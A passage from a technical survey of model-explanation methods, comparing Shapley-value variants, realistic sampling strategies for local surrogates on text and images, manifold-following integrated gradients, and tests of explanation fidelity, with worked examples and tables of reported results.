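$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

An improbable hybrid contributes almost nothing, whatever the model's output. The method keeps linearity, and keeps symmetry when both the model and the density are symmetric. But the scores add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$ instead of the difference in output, and a feature the model doesn't use is guaranteed a score of zero only if the density doesn't depend on it either.

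These losses are serious. The method explains the product $f \cdot p$, so even a model with a constant non-zero output gets non-zero scores whenever $x$ and the baseline differ in density. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give a worse example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density contains the factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which cancels the model, so the product depends only on $x_2$. When the baselines come from the data, $x_1$ therefore gets a score of zero, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

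Yeh and colleagues built a census model with a deliberate bias by sex, then changed its outputs on inputs away from the data, keeping more than 99 percent of its test predictions the same. The scores for sex fell sharply under Baseline Shapley and by more than half under two conditional methods, but only slightly under the joint baseline. (For one of the conditional methods, they altered the explainer's surrogate instead of the model.) On 50 ImageNet photographs, the joint baseline had the best deletion score for the product $f \cdot p$, but for the model's output alone it scored 0.549, worse than Baseline Shapley's 0.504. One would expect this from a method that explains the product.

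### Discarding unrealistic hybrids

Taufiq and colleagues instead choose a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic inputs and average the model's output only over hybrids inside it. With Janzing and colleagues' view of the inputs, their ManifoldShap uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\big].$$

In practice, one generates the usual marginal hybrids, discards those that a classifier places outside the region, and averages the model's outputs on the rest. The region might be all inputs whose density exceeds some threshold, or the smallest set that contains a chosen share of the data.

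Changes to the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ do not affect the scores. The method keeps linearity, and the scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output in the region. The Dummy axiom holds only if $\mathcal{Z}$ is a box, with a separate range for each feature, and the unused feature never leaves its range. Correlated data fill a narrow ellipse, so a region that follows them closely is not a box.

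The methods give the following scores for the worked example. The joint baseline method uses $(0,0)$ as its baseline and a density scaled to peak at 1.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Joint baseline | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ManifoldShap, region with 99% of the data | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ManifoldShap, region with 99.9% of the data | 1.5 | 0.5 |

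ManifoldShap is a compromise, because widening the region moves the scores towards the marginal values and makes them easier to manipulate. Even when the region excludes only one record in a thousand, the unused feature gets a quarter of the credit. Restricting the queries also wastes many of them, since only 21 percent of the hybrids with $x_2 = 2$ fall in the 99 percent region, and none would if the data lay exactly on a line.

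Taufiq and colleagues tested a similar case, with a correlation of 0.85 and 500 inputs. The unused feature ranked first for more than 30 percent of inputs under conditional values, about 20 percent under the joint baseline with random baselines, 4 percent under ManifoldShap and none under marginal values. They then changed the model outside the region that holds 99.9 percent of the data. After the change, the second feature ranked first for more than half of the inputs under marginal values and about 10 percent under ManifoldShap. In theory ManifoldShap's scores shouldn't have changed, so the increase presumably comes from sampling or from errors in estimating the region.

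Taufiq and colleagues also repeated an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020, on data about 6,172 criminal defendants. They made two irrelevant columns correlate with race. The classifier uses only race for realistic inputs and those two columns for all others. Marginal, conditional and joint baseline values all ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. But the attacker and the explainer apparently used the same region $\mathcal{Z}$, which a real auditor wouldn't know. If the auditor's region were wider than the attacker's, the explainer would still query the classifier on some of the misleading hybrids.

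### Debugging, contesting a decision, and unusual inputs

A developer who is debugging a model usually wants to know which columns it uses. Marginal values are better for this, because conditional values are identical for models that use different copies of the same information. Unrealistic inputs can also occur when something breaks. If a faulty data feed fills one column with zeros, the model will receive the kind of hybrid input that conditional values exclude. The developer should still check which queries produced a high score, since a forest like the one in Hooker and Mentch's simulation may depend on a feature only where there are no data.

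A conditional value can give someone contesting a decision a false reason for it, because it can credit a feature that the model never reads. US banks have to state the real basis for a refusal, and such a feature can't be part of it. Marginal values avoid this mistake, but a bank that wanted to deceive could manipulate them through the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. An auditor who suspects this can compare them with values restricted to a plausible region and investigate any large difference. For an applicant who alleges indirect discrimination, the model's decisions for men and women are better evidence than either kind of value, because a zero marginal value for sex doesn't rule it out and a non-zero conditional value doesn't prove it.

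Conditional values are least useful for predicting what a model will do with unusual inputs. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ have the same conditional values when the features are always equal, but for the input $(2, 0)$ they return 2, 0 and 1. Marginal values distinguish these models and, because the models are linear, also predict their outputs correctly. With a more irregular model, a marginal value averages over so many hybrids that it is little help in predicting the output for any one of them, and it is better to run the model on the unusual input directly. The answer may hold only for that trained model, since Hooker and Mentch's networks disagreed most where they had no data.

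## Ways to draw realistic samples near an input

An explainer that queries the model only on realistic inputs can reuse existing records or use a second model to generate new ones. Methods that make their queries more realistic often also move them closer to the explained input, or choose them so that the prediction changes more often. Any improvement may come from one of these other changes, and few experiments separate the effects.

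### Reusing real records

The simplest approach is to run the model on the $k$ stored records nearest to the input and fit a surrogate to the outputs. The number $k$ sets the neighbourhood's size, so the neighbourhood widens where data are sparse. Apart from errors in the data, none of the queries can be impossible. (Neighbourhood SHAP also relies on nearby records, but it mixes their values with the input's, so its queries are new.)

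The data may contain too few useful records, though. Suppose one borrower in 200 has ten or more missed payments, and one in 50 of those has a credit limit close to the applicant's. A bank with 100,000 records then has about ten comparable borrowers. A linear surrogate with ten features has eleven coefficients, counting the constant, so infinitely many surrogates would fit those ten records perfectly.

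Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, don't select records by distance. Their method, SLISE, looks for a linear surrogate that passes exactly through the explained record and comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the model's output on as many other records as possible. Leaving out the penalties that keep the coefficients small, it minimises

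$$\sum_{i:\,|r_i| \le \varepsilon} \left(\frac{r_i^2}{n} - \varepsilon^2\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the surrogate's error on record $i$ and $n$ is the number of records. Each record within the tolerance lowers the sum by almost $\varepsilon^2$, and the others have no effect. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so SLISE starts with a smoothed version of the problem and gradually sharpens it.

The tolerance takes the place of a radius, with smaller values giving more local explanations. Björklund and colleagues chose the tolerance at which a general fit, not tied to any one record, covered as close as possible to half of the data. The resulting neighbourhood is very large and may not surround the input. Suppose a model with one feature outputs 0 below $z = 1$ and $z - 0.5$ from there on, and SLISE is used to explain the output at $z = 0.5$. A flat line through the explained point fits all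 the records below 1, and a line with slope 1 through the same point fits all the records above 1. If 60 percent of the records lie above 1, SLISE returns the line with slope 1, although the model is flat around the input.

The user can change which question the explanation answers by supplying different records. To explain why a network read a handwritten digit as a 2, Björklund and colleagues supplied a set of images, half of which the network read as 2s. To see how the network distinguishes 2s from 3s, the user would supply only images of those two digits. But if two features always change together in the data, no choice of real records can separate their effects. One of SLISE's penalties then tends to make the explanation attribute most of the effect to one of the two features.

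### Sampling from a fitted density or an autoencoder

A generator can fill the gaps between records. Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, describe a general scheme for this, in which the generator takes the input and a radius $r$ and produces one new input at a time. The explainer runs the model on these inputs in batches, refits the surrogate after each batch, and stops when the coefficients and the error have settled. They tried four generators:

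| Generator | How it makes a new input | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| KDEGen | Picks a real record near the input and adds a little normally distributed noise | Distance from the input to the real record |
| KDEPCAGen | Does the same after compressing the features into a few combinations that capture most of their variation | The same distance, measured after compression |
| VAEGen | Encodes the input with an autoencoder, shifts each number in the code at random, and decodes the result | The shift in each number |
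| Word2VecGen | Replaces one word with another that occurs in similar contexts | Distance between the two words' embeddings |

A radius in an autoencoder's code space is hard to interpret because the same shift may change the decoded input a lot in one region and hardly at all in another.

The clearest test used points scattered closely around a spiral. A neural network learned to predict how far along the spiral a point lies, given its two coordinates. Botari and colleagues explained the prediction at $(0, 8)$, the top of one of the turns, where the spiral runs almost horizontally and moving 1 to the left adds about 1 to the distance along it. MeLIME, using KDEGen, assigned most of the importance to the first coordinate, with the correct sign, whereas LIME assigned more to the second.

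LIME's answer is wrong for this neighbourhood but understandable. The length is about 32 at the explained point and about 2 where the next turn inward passes through about $(0, 1.6)$. From one turn to the next, the length rises by almost 5 for each unit of the second coordinate, so a surrogate whose queries reach the inner turn will tend to give that coordinate more weight. MeLIME's queries were both more realistic and closer to the input than LIME's, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. A test on flower measurements, where LIME's surrogate differed from the model by about 0.12 and MeLIME's by at most 0.04, doesn't show this either. A smaller neighbourhood would usually reduce this error by itself.

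In an example with film reviews, replacing "refreshing" with "dull" lowered the probability of a positive review from 0.71 to 0.47. The generator also produced "elegant technology for touching masses", which raised the probability to 0.82. This phrase is barely grammatical, but the classifier uses only which words occur, not their order, so bad grammar in itself doesn't affect its predictions. How much fluent queries help a text explainer therefore depends on the model.

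Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, came closest to varying only how realistic the samples were. They trained a random forest on a noisy version of the half-moons data and drew queries uniformly from a small square around each of 50 inputs. They then transformed the queries step by step to resemble the data, and compared them with real data from the same square. As the queries became more realistic, the surrogate's coefficients approached those of a surrogate fitted to the real data.

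This result shows that realism can affect an explanation independently of the neighbourhood's size. It doesn't show that realism improves the explanation, because the test treats the surrogate fitted to real data as the right answer. Kleinlein and colleagues themselves say the result may seem "somewhat trivial".

### Deleting words and rewriting a sentence

LIME explains text classifiers by deleting words at random, which often leaves fragments. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The soup was not bad" an 80 percent probability of being positive, and the explainer varies only the last two words. The table, whose probabilities are invented, shows what remains after deletion and what a language model might write instead.

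| Original words kept | Deletion | Neutral replacements | Opposite replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | The soup was not bad (0.80) | The soup was not bad (0.80) | The soup was not bad (0.80) |
| "bad" | The soup was bad (0.06) | The soup was quite bad (0.04) | The soup was very bad (0.04) |
| "not" | The soup was not (0.30) | The soup was not hot (0.26) | The soup was not good (0.10) |
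| Neither | The soup was (0.50) | The soup was quite hot (0.70) | The soup was very good (0.98) |

If the four versions count equally, a word's coefficient is the average difference that its presence makes to the output:

| | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Neutral replacements | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Opposite replacements | −0.06 | −0.12 |

Deleting a word leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, but if it also breaks the grammar, the change in the classifier's output combines the word's contribution with the effect of the broken grammar. The 0.30 for "The soup was not" may reflect how the classifier handles fragments more than the contribution of "bad".

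Fluent rewriting avoids fragments but adds new words. When "good" replaces "bad", the output changes both because "bad" was removed and because "good" was added. The surrogate records only which original words remain, so it can't separate the two effects. In this example, the choice of replacements even determines whether "not" counts for or against a positive review. With either approach, a linear surrogate can't represent how "not" reverses the meaning of the next word.

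### Starting from texts with the opposite prediction

Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, use real texts to decide how far to look. Their method relies on an autoencoder for texts:

1. Find the real texts that the model puts in the other class and whose codes are nearest to the input's. These are the landmarks.
2. Draw lines between pairs of landmarks in the code space and decode points along them into new texts.
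3. From each new text that the model still puts in the other class, draw a line to the input and decode points along it too.
4. Make the closest texts of the other class the new landmarks, and repeat until no closer ones turn up.
5. Keep the texts closest to the input, in equal numbers from both classes, and fit a linear surrogate to the words they contain.

The neighbourhood's size depends on how far from the input the prediction changes, as it does in LocalSurrogate. The surrogate also scores words that aren't in the input, which can reveal unexpected behaviour. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the review "the desserts were very bland". One generated neighbour was "the sausage were very good", which the model classified as negative. The word "sausage" was rare in the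 training data and more than four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones.

The same paper introduces XPROB, which needs no neural generator. It starts from the 80 most similar real texts with the opposite prediction and inserts the input's words into them one at a time. It uses word counts from real texts to find where each word best fits between its neighbours, with a penalty for replacing many words. The results are often ungrammatical, such as "the desserts are very delicious too bland".

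Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, compared both methods with LIME and with two others that use the same autoencoder as XPROAX. XSPELLS samples its code space at random, and ABELE searches it with a genetic algorithm. The test masks the words that an explanation marks as supporting the prediction, inserts those it marks as opposing it, and measures how far the model's confidence falls. These are the results for BERT, a widely used language model, on two sets of reviews:

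| Method | Fall in confidence, Amazon | Fall in confidence, Yelp | Seconds per explanation, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.346 | 0.366 | 0.16 |
| XSPELLS | 0.096 | 0.231 | 11.9 |
| ABELE | 0.358 | 0.407 | 364 |
| XPROAX | 0.583 | 0.770 | 9.0 |
| XPROB | 0.584 | 0.760 | 1.0 |

Realism doesn't explain this pattern. Of the three methods with the same autoencoder, one did worse than LIME and another only slightly better, while XPROB's clumsy texts worked as well as XPROAX's. XPROAX and XPROB both start from real texts with the opposite prediction and move towards the input, so the choice of neighbourhood probably matters more than fluency. The test also favours them because, unlike LIME, they can suggest new words to insert.

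XPROAX can still give poor explanations if its generator is bad. Cai and colleagues tested this on an earlier classifier for the Amazon reviews. The classifier's confidence fell by 0.567 with the usual autoencoder and by 0.464 when they cut the autoencoder's code from 128 numbers to 32. With a variational autoencoder, which reconstructed texts much less accurately, confidence fell by between 0.27 and 0.33, less than the 0.343 for LIME. That version produced texts like "where s roy with the rest?" as neighbours of "stay the hell away from this book".

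Cai and colleagues also checked whether a word gets similar scores in similar sentences, using 200 groups of five short reviews with the same adjective and noun. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, XPROB scored 0.888, LIME 0.819 and XPROAX 0.776. XPROAX generates more varied texts, which they think makes its explanations less consistent.

### Variants written by a language model

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps that LIME leaves in a text. The language model writes 20 variants, each for a different choice of words to keep, and must copy the kept words exactly. In half of the variants, the new words should preserve the prediction, and in the other half they should push it towards another class. The surrogate gives more weight to variants that resemble the original in wording and meaning. The number of gaps and the language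 model's choice of words determine how far the variants are from the original, because the method sets no radius.

They mainly criticize LLiMe, an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase freely. A paraphrase may change the vocabulary, tone and sentence structure at once, so the surrogate doesn't show which change affected the prediction. Keeping some words fixed reduces this problem, but the replacements still have effects of their own, as in the soup example.

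Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on 50 texts from each of three data sets, using BERT classifiers. They measured how well the attributions agreed with the words people had marked as justifying the label. The score is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
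| Shapley values | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the best score in every column, but the scores measure agreement with people, not fidelity to the model. A faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on "sausage" would look wrong to most people. LIME's scores are also suspiciously low. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences provide no signal about grammar, but uninformative attributions would score near 0.5, and LIME's score far below that. Reversing its rankings would give 0.664 for hate speech and 0.745 for grammar, both better than LIME-LLM. Deletion evidently does provide a signal, and the low scores may come from how the comparison handles the sign of the attributions.

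Some of the agreement may also come from the method's design. For variants that should change the prediction, the method tends to mask words that seem important, such as strong sentiment words. If those words are missing mainly from these variants, the surrogate will assign them importance partly for that reason. The explanation then reflects the language model's choice of important words as well as the classifier's behavior. Deleting the same words without replacing them could isolate the benefit of fluency, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

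The choice of language model affects the results too. For sentiment, the score was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86 percent of the hate-speech texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. With Claude, LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per explanation, and LLiMe took over four minutes.

### Filling in parts of an image

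For images, the counterpart of rewriting is inpainting, in which a network fills a hidden area with plausible content. By default, LIME instead paints each hidden patch in its average colour. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, use a photograph of a sticking plaster to show why this can fail. None of the eight rules they tried for choosing a fill colour made the plaster the most important patch. A fill colour may be close to the original, and the outline of a patch can reveal what was there.

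LILI replaces LIME's fill colour with content generated by an inpainting network called LaMa and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. It did identify the plaster. But inpainting can restore the object it is supposed to remove. In a photograph of rose hips, the patches missed a thin edge of the fruit, and LaMa used that edge to paint the rose hips back in. LILI therefore expands each hidden area by a few pixels.

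Lindl and colleagues compared LILI with LIME and with LIME-G, an earlier method that uses an older inpainting network. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images. They scored explanation quality by whether the highlighted patches fit in a small crop that the model still recognises, and agreement by how similar the patch rankings were across ten runs, with a maximum of 1. For both inpainting methods, the quality scores and times are for areas expanded by 3 pixels, and the agreement scores are for areas expanded by 5 pixels.

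| Method | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | Explanation quality (lower is better) | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.70 | 0.723 | 8.9 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.82 | 0.852 | 12.3 |

LILI hides patches in the same way as LIME, so a narrower choice of masks can't explain its better quality score. Realism alone doesn't explain the scores either, because LIME-G's images were less realistic than LIME's and its explanations still scored slightly better. LILI's average advantage over LIME is also small, at 0.19, while the scores for the middle half of the 100 images span more than 1 point for each method.

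An inpainter that restored every object perfectly would have the lowest distance from real photographs but reveal nothing about the model, so a very low distance isn't necessarily good. LaMa's fill for a patch depends on which other patches are hidden, so the same patch can get different contents in different variants, which lowers the agreement between runs.

Blurring a patch, adding noise to it or changing its contrast takes less computation than inpainting. Kleinlein and colleagues tried these distortions and compared the explanations of clean photographs with those of distorted versions. When the patches were distorted in the same way as the photograph, explanations made with LIME's usual distance measure changed no more than under standard LIME, and sometimes less. A distance measure based on human vision made the explanations even more similar, but it only changes how much each query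 counts, not how realistic it is. They also measured the absolute difference between explanations, but a mild blur that hardly affects the prediction makes the attributions small, so their differences are small too, whether or not the explanations are more reliable.

### Changing the whole image

Hiding patches at random works badly when a feature covers many of them. If a person's hair covers ten patches and each disappears with probability one half, all the hair disappears in only one variant out of 1,024. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, therefore let a generative model change the whole image. They require three properties of the samples:

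- **Distribution alignment.** The samples should be in-distribution.
- **Diversity.** They should vary in many directions and cross the nearby decision boundaries.
- **Locality.** They should stay near the original.

These requirements conflict. Returning the original every time would satisfy the first and third perfectly but provide no diversity, which usually requires larger changes.

The faster of POMELO's two samplers uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a code and back without loss. It mixes the image's code $z$ with the code $z^*$ of a random image:

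$$\tilde z = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\,z^*.$$

One sampler moves the image's code toward that of a random face. For each number in the code, it draws a separate $\lambda$, the fraction of the distance to move, from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. The mean and standard deviation determine the neighbourhood's size, and on average they place a sample's code halfway to the random face's. The other sampler uses a diffusion model to turn the image into noise by a reversible process, then remove the noise with a little randomness. Ademi and colleagues chose the settings by looking at the resulting images.

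POMELO scores each patch by its similarity to the original, because patches are no longer simply present or absent. It then fits a linear surrogate to these scores. The scores measure how much a patch changed but not how, so hair that turns grey and hair that turns blond can get the same score.

They tested the method on a classifier that predicts hair colour from portraits of celebrities. To measure realism, they calculated how far the samples were from typical portraits in a network's internal features:

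| Images | Distance from typical portraits |
|---|---|
| Flow samples | 398 |
| Real portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion samples | 415 |
| Inpainted patches | 418 |
| Patches in their average colour | 423 |
| Blurred patches | 496 |
| Grey patches | 611 |
| Photographs of unrelated objects | 640 |
| Black patches | 717 |

By this measure, portraits with black patches were less typical than photographs of animals and vehicles. The black patches also skewed the classifier's predictions towards black hair. But portraits with average-colour patches, LIME's default, were almost as typical as real portraits.

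POMELO's attributions, especially those from the flow, matched the areas that people had outlined better than LIME's did. POMELO's advantage over average-colour patches probably comes mostly from samples that change the prediction. Average-colour patches rank poorly on diversity because replacing hair with its average colour barely changes its colour. A smaller neighbourhood can't explain the advantage, since average-colour patches stay closer to the original than POMELO's samples do, and the difference in realism is small.

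A sampler that changes an image realistically changes correlated features together. Ademi and colleagues imagine data in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The sampler would change the hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both, even if the classifier looked only at the hair. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations. But it shares a problem with conditional Shapley values, which can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

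Generating 1,000 samples took about 2 seconds with ordinary LIME, 5 seconds with the flow and 35 seconds with the diffusion model. The flow and diffusion samplers need training data similar to that of the model being explained, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Samples that leave the prediction unchanged

If the model's output is the same for every sample, the best surrogate is a constant and every attribution is zero. This can happen when a realistic sampler restores what the explainer removed or replaces a word with a synonym. LIME-LLM's instructions forbid synonyms for important words in the variants meant to change the prediction, because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great".

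Slow generators make the problem worse because there is time to draw only a few samples. If 2 percent of the variants change the prediction, a set of 20 contains none of them about 67 percent of the time, while a set of 1,000 almost always contains several.

Choosing samples by their prediction, as XPROAX does when it keeps equal numbers from both classes, solves this problem but exaggerates the attributions. Suppose an explainer replaces a word in half of its variants, which changes the prediction in 10 percent of them, and nothing else changes it. With 1 for the original prediction and 0 for the other, the word's coefficient is 0.10. If the explainer then keeps equal numbers from both classes, about 68 percent of the remaining variants without the word have the other prediction, and the coefficient rises to 0.68. The ranking of the words may still be right, but the scores no longer measure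 how much a typical replacement matters.

### Paths that follow the data

Integrated gradients can also use a generator, to replace its straight path with one that stays near the data. In Manifold Integrated Gradients, the generator is a variational autoencoder. If $D$ is its decoder and $J$ the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a path $z(t)$ through the code space has the length

$$\int_0^1 \lVert J(z(t))\,z'(t) \rVert\,dt,$$

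which is the distance that the decoded image $D(z(t))$ travels in pixel space. The method looks for the shortest such path from the baseline to the input and adds up the model's gradients along it. The baseline still determines how far the queries go, and the quality of the autoencoder determines how realistic they are.

Geodesic integrated gradients, from *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, uses the model being explained to measure path length. A step counts as longer where the model's output changes quickly, so the shortest path avoids those regions where possible. This does not by itself keep the path near the data.

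A curved path can give credit to a feature that has the same value at both ends, which a straight path never does. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the baseline is $(-1, 0)$, the input is $(1, 0)$ and the model is $f(x) = x_1 x_2$. The output is 0 at both ends. On the straight line between them, $x_2$ is always 0, and both features get a score of 0. Along the upper half of the circle, the scores are

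$$\phi_1 = \int x_2\,dx_1 = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57, \qquad \phi_2 = \int x_1\,dx_2 = -\frac{\pi}{2} \approx -1.57.$$

The signs are reversed along the lower half. Both routes are equally short and realistic, so staying on the manifold doesn't determine the explanation. Kavak and Wachinger compared learned and straight paths and found that realistic paths don't reliably score better in practice either.

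## How to check an explanation against the model

Anyone who can run the model can test an explanation on inputs the explainer didn't use. If the explanation is a surrogate, the test compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's. The score depends on the distribution of the test inputs, so it can't be interpreted unless the tester states that distribution.

Even with a named distribution, an average can hide a poor fit at the explained input. If one divides the evaluation distribution $\mu$ into separate regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$, the overall squared error is

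$$D_\mu(g,f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_{\mu(\cdot \mid A_k)}(g,f),$$

where $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of test inputs in region $A_k$ and the other factor is the average error there. Suppose the region around the input contains 1 percent of the test inputs. If the error is 0.25 there and 0.01 everywhere else, the overall error is 0.0124, which looks excellent.

### Errors near the input and further away

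Burger demonstrated the problem on the half-moons data, using a small neural network as the black box. The 50 explained inputs all lay on the decision boundary, where the network gave each class a probability of about 50 percent. For each input, Burger generated 3,000 queries by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features, then fitted a logistic surrogate to them. Burger tested the surrogate on 4,500 new queries generated the same way.

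The table includes a skill score, $1 - D_\mu(g,f)/D_\mu(r,f)$, where $r$ always predicts the model's average output on the fitting queries. A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the model, and 0 means it is no better than $r$.

| Distance from the input | Share of test queries | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
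| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's error near the input was twice its overall error. At the explained inputs themselves, its probability was wrong by 19 percentage points on average.

The overall score could not have shown this. Only 4.3 percent of the queries are near the input, so an overall error of 0.054 is compatible with any error there up to 0.054/0.043, or about 1.25. The squared difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the local error could have any possible value. The problem gets much worse with more features. With ten instead of two, only about 1.5 in a billion of these queries would fall within 0.3 of the input. A tester who wants to measure local fidelity has to draw test inputs directly from that small region.

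The experiment doesn't show how often surrogates fit badly near the input. Burger chose inputs on a curved boundary, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 covers most of the two crescents, so the surrogates fitted mainly distant points. Narrower noise would probably have reduced the error near the input.

### Improbable and impossible samples

A surrogate can also fit well on inputs that never occur, so the samples need checking too. Burger tested two samplers on a pair of normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.95. One added independent noise to each feature, and the other added noise with the same correlation as the data. A sample counted as improbable if its density was as low as that of the least probable tenth of genuine records.

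| Width of the noise, relative to the data | Improbable, independent noise | Improbable, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 66.8% | 17.7% |

The correlated noise's rate of zero improbable samples suggests that the explained inputs lay well inside the data. If they had been random records, about 11 percent of the samples would have been improbable even at the smallest width. The zero rate doesn't make the noise more realistic than real data, of which 9.8 percent counted as improbable.

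On real measurements of breast tumours, the benefit of correlated noise depended on the features. Radius and perimeter have a correlation of 0.998, and 66.4 percent of their samples were improbable with independent noise, compared with 11.7 percent with correlated noise. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of 0.31, the figures were 7.5 and 7.3 percent.

Giving the noise the same correlations as the data did not reduce the share of impossible samples. On five numerical features from US census data, 72.9 percent of samples broke a physical constraint with independent noise and 73.2 percent did with correlated noise. Most had a negative capital gain or loss, because both are usually zero and the noise is symmetric. Drawing complete records from the 150 nearest ones produced no violations.

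Only 0.2 percent of the samples from LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint, but Burger tested it on a different set of six features, which left out capital gains and losses. Almost all the samples had fractional ages or working hours, which may or may not affect the model's output. A report that gives a violation rate should therefore list the constraints it counts.

### Six ways to sample for the same explanation

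Burger then compared six samplers on the census data to test whether the sampler changes the explanation, using 250 inputs to a random forest. Five started from the 150 training records nearest to the input. They drew complete records, drew them again, or shuffled the values of some or all features among the records to break up the combinations. The sixth was LIME's own sampler with binning turned off, which draws from the whole population. Burger fitted every surrogate with LIME's weighted regression and tested it on the 50 nearest real records that neither the forest nor the surrogates had used.

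| Sampler | Squared error on nearby records | Error at the input | Top feature differs from first row | Anomalous samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete nearby records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – | 4.2% |
| The same, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| Categories shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| All features shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
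| LIME's own | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

A sample counted as anomalous if it was unusually far from its nearest neighbours in a separate set of real records. By the same standard, 10.1 percent of new real records were anomalous.

The experiment can't establish that realistic samples make explanations more accurate. Shuffling hardly increased the anomaly rate, probably because the 150 nearest records already resembled one another. The five local samplers were therefore almost equal in both fidelity and realism. LIME's sampler was less realistic, but it also covered a much wider area and had a different centre. Burger acknowledges that any of these differences could explain its larger error.

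Burger's test also favoured the local samplers, because both they and the test drew from records near the input. LIME fitted its surrogate to the whole population, and a test on the whole population might have reversed the result. Burger's test is the right one for a user who wants to understand similar people, and LIME's error on it shows what can happen when a surrogate is fitted to a much wider distribution than the one it is evaluated on.

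The most useful finding may be that equally accurate surrogates can explain the same prediction differently. Shuffling all the features left the error on nearby records almost unchanged, but the top feature differed for one input in five. Some of these differences were due to chance, since redrawing the sample alone changed the top feature in 8 percent of cases.

### Scores that remove features

Many attributions come without a surrogate, so researchers test them by removing features and observing the output. Shanklin and colleagues show that common versions of this test can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model's score for refusal is

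$$s = 0.6\,\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3,$$

where the features record missed payments, a bankruptcy and a maxed-out credit line. An applicant has all three, so the score is 1. One explanation names the missed payments and another the credit line. A sufficiency test keeps only the named feature and prefers the missed payments, which alone give 0.6 against 0.4 for the credit line. A comprehensiveness test removes only the named feature. It prefers the credit line, because without it the score falls to 0.6, whereas without the missed payments it stays at 1. The results differ because the sufficiency test queries the model far from the applicant's record and the comprehensiveness test queries it nearby.

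For some scores, one can even calculate which attribution will win. Infidelity measures the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change when a random amount $I$ is subtracted from the input. Sarpong and Commey give the attribution that minimises it:

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}[I I^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big].$$

The best attribution for a given test comes from a linear regression on the test queries, so it depends on the test distribution. For $f(z) = z^2$ at $z = 1$, if the test moves the input by 0.1 in either direction, the best attribution is 2, which is the gradient. If the test always sets the input to 0, the best attribution is 1.

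### Why insertion and deletion scores are circular

Insertion and deletion scores have the same problem. They are computed by running the model on partly blanked-out images, which many explainers also use to produce their attributions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, a method that measures the effect of zeroing each feature, should in theory set the upper limit on tests of that effect. It would score highest because it makes the same measurement as the test.

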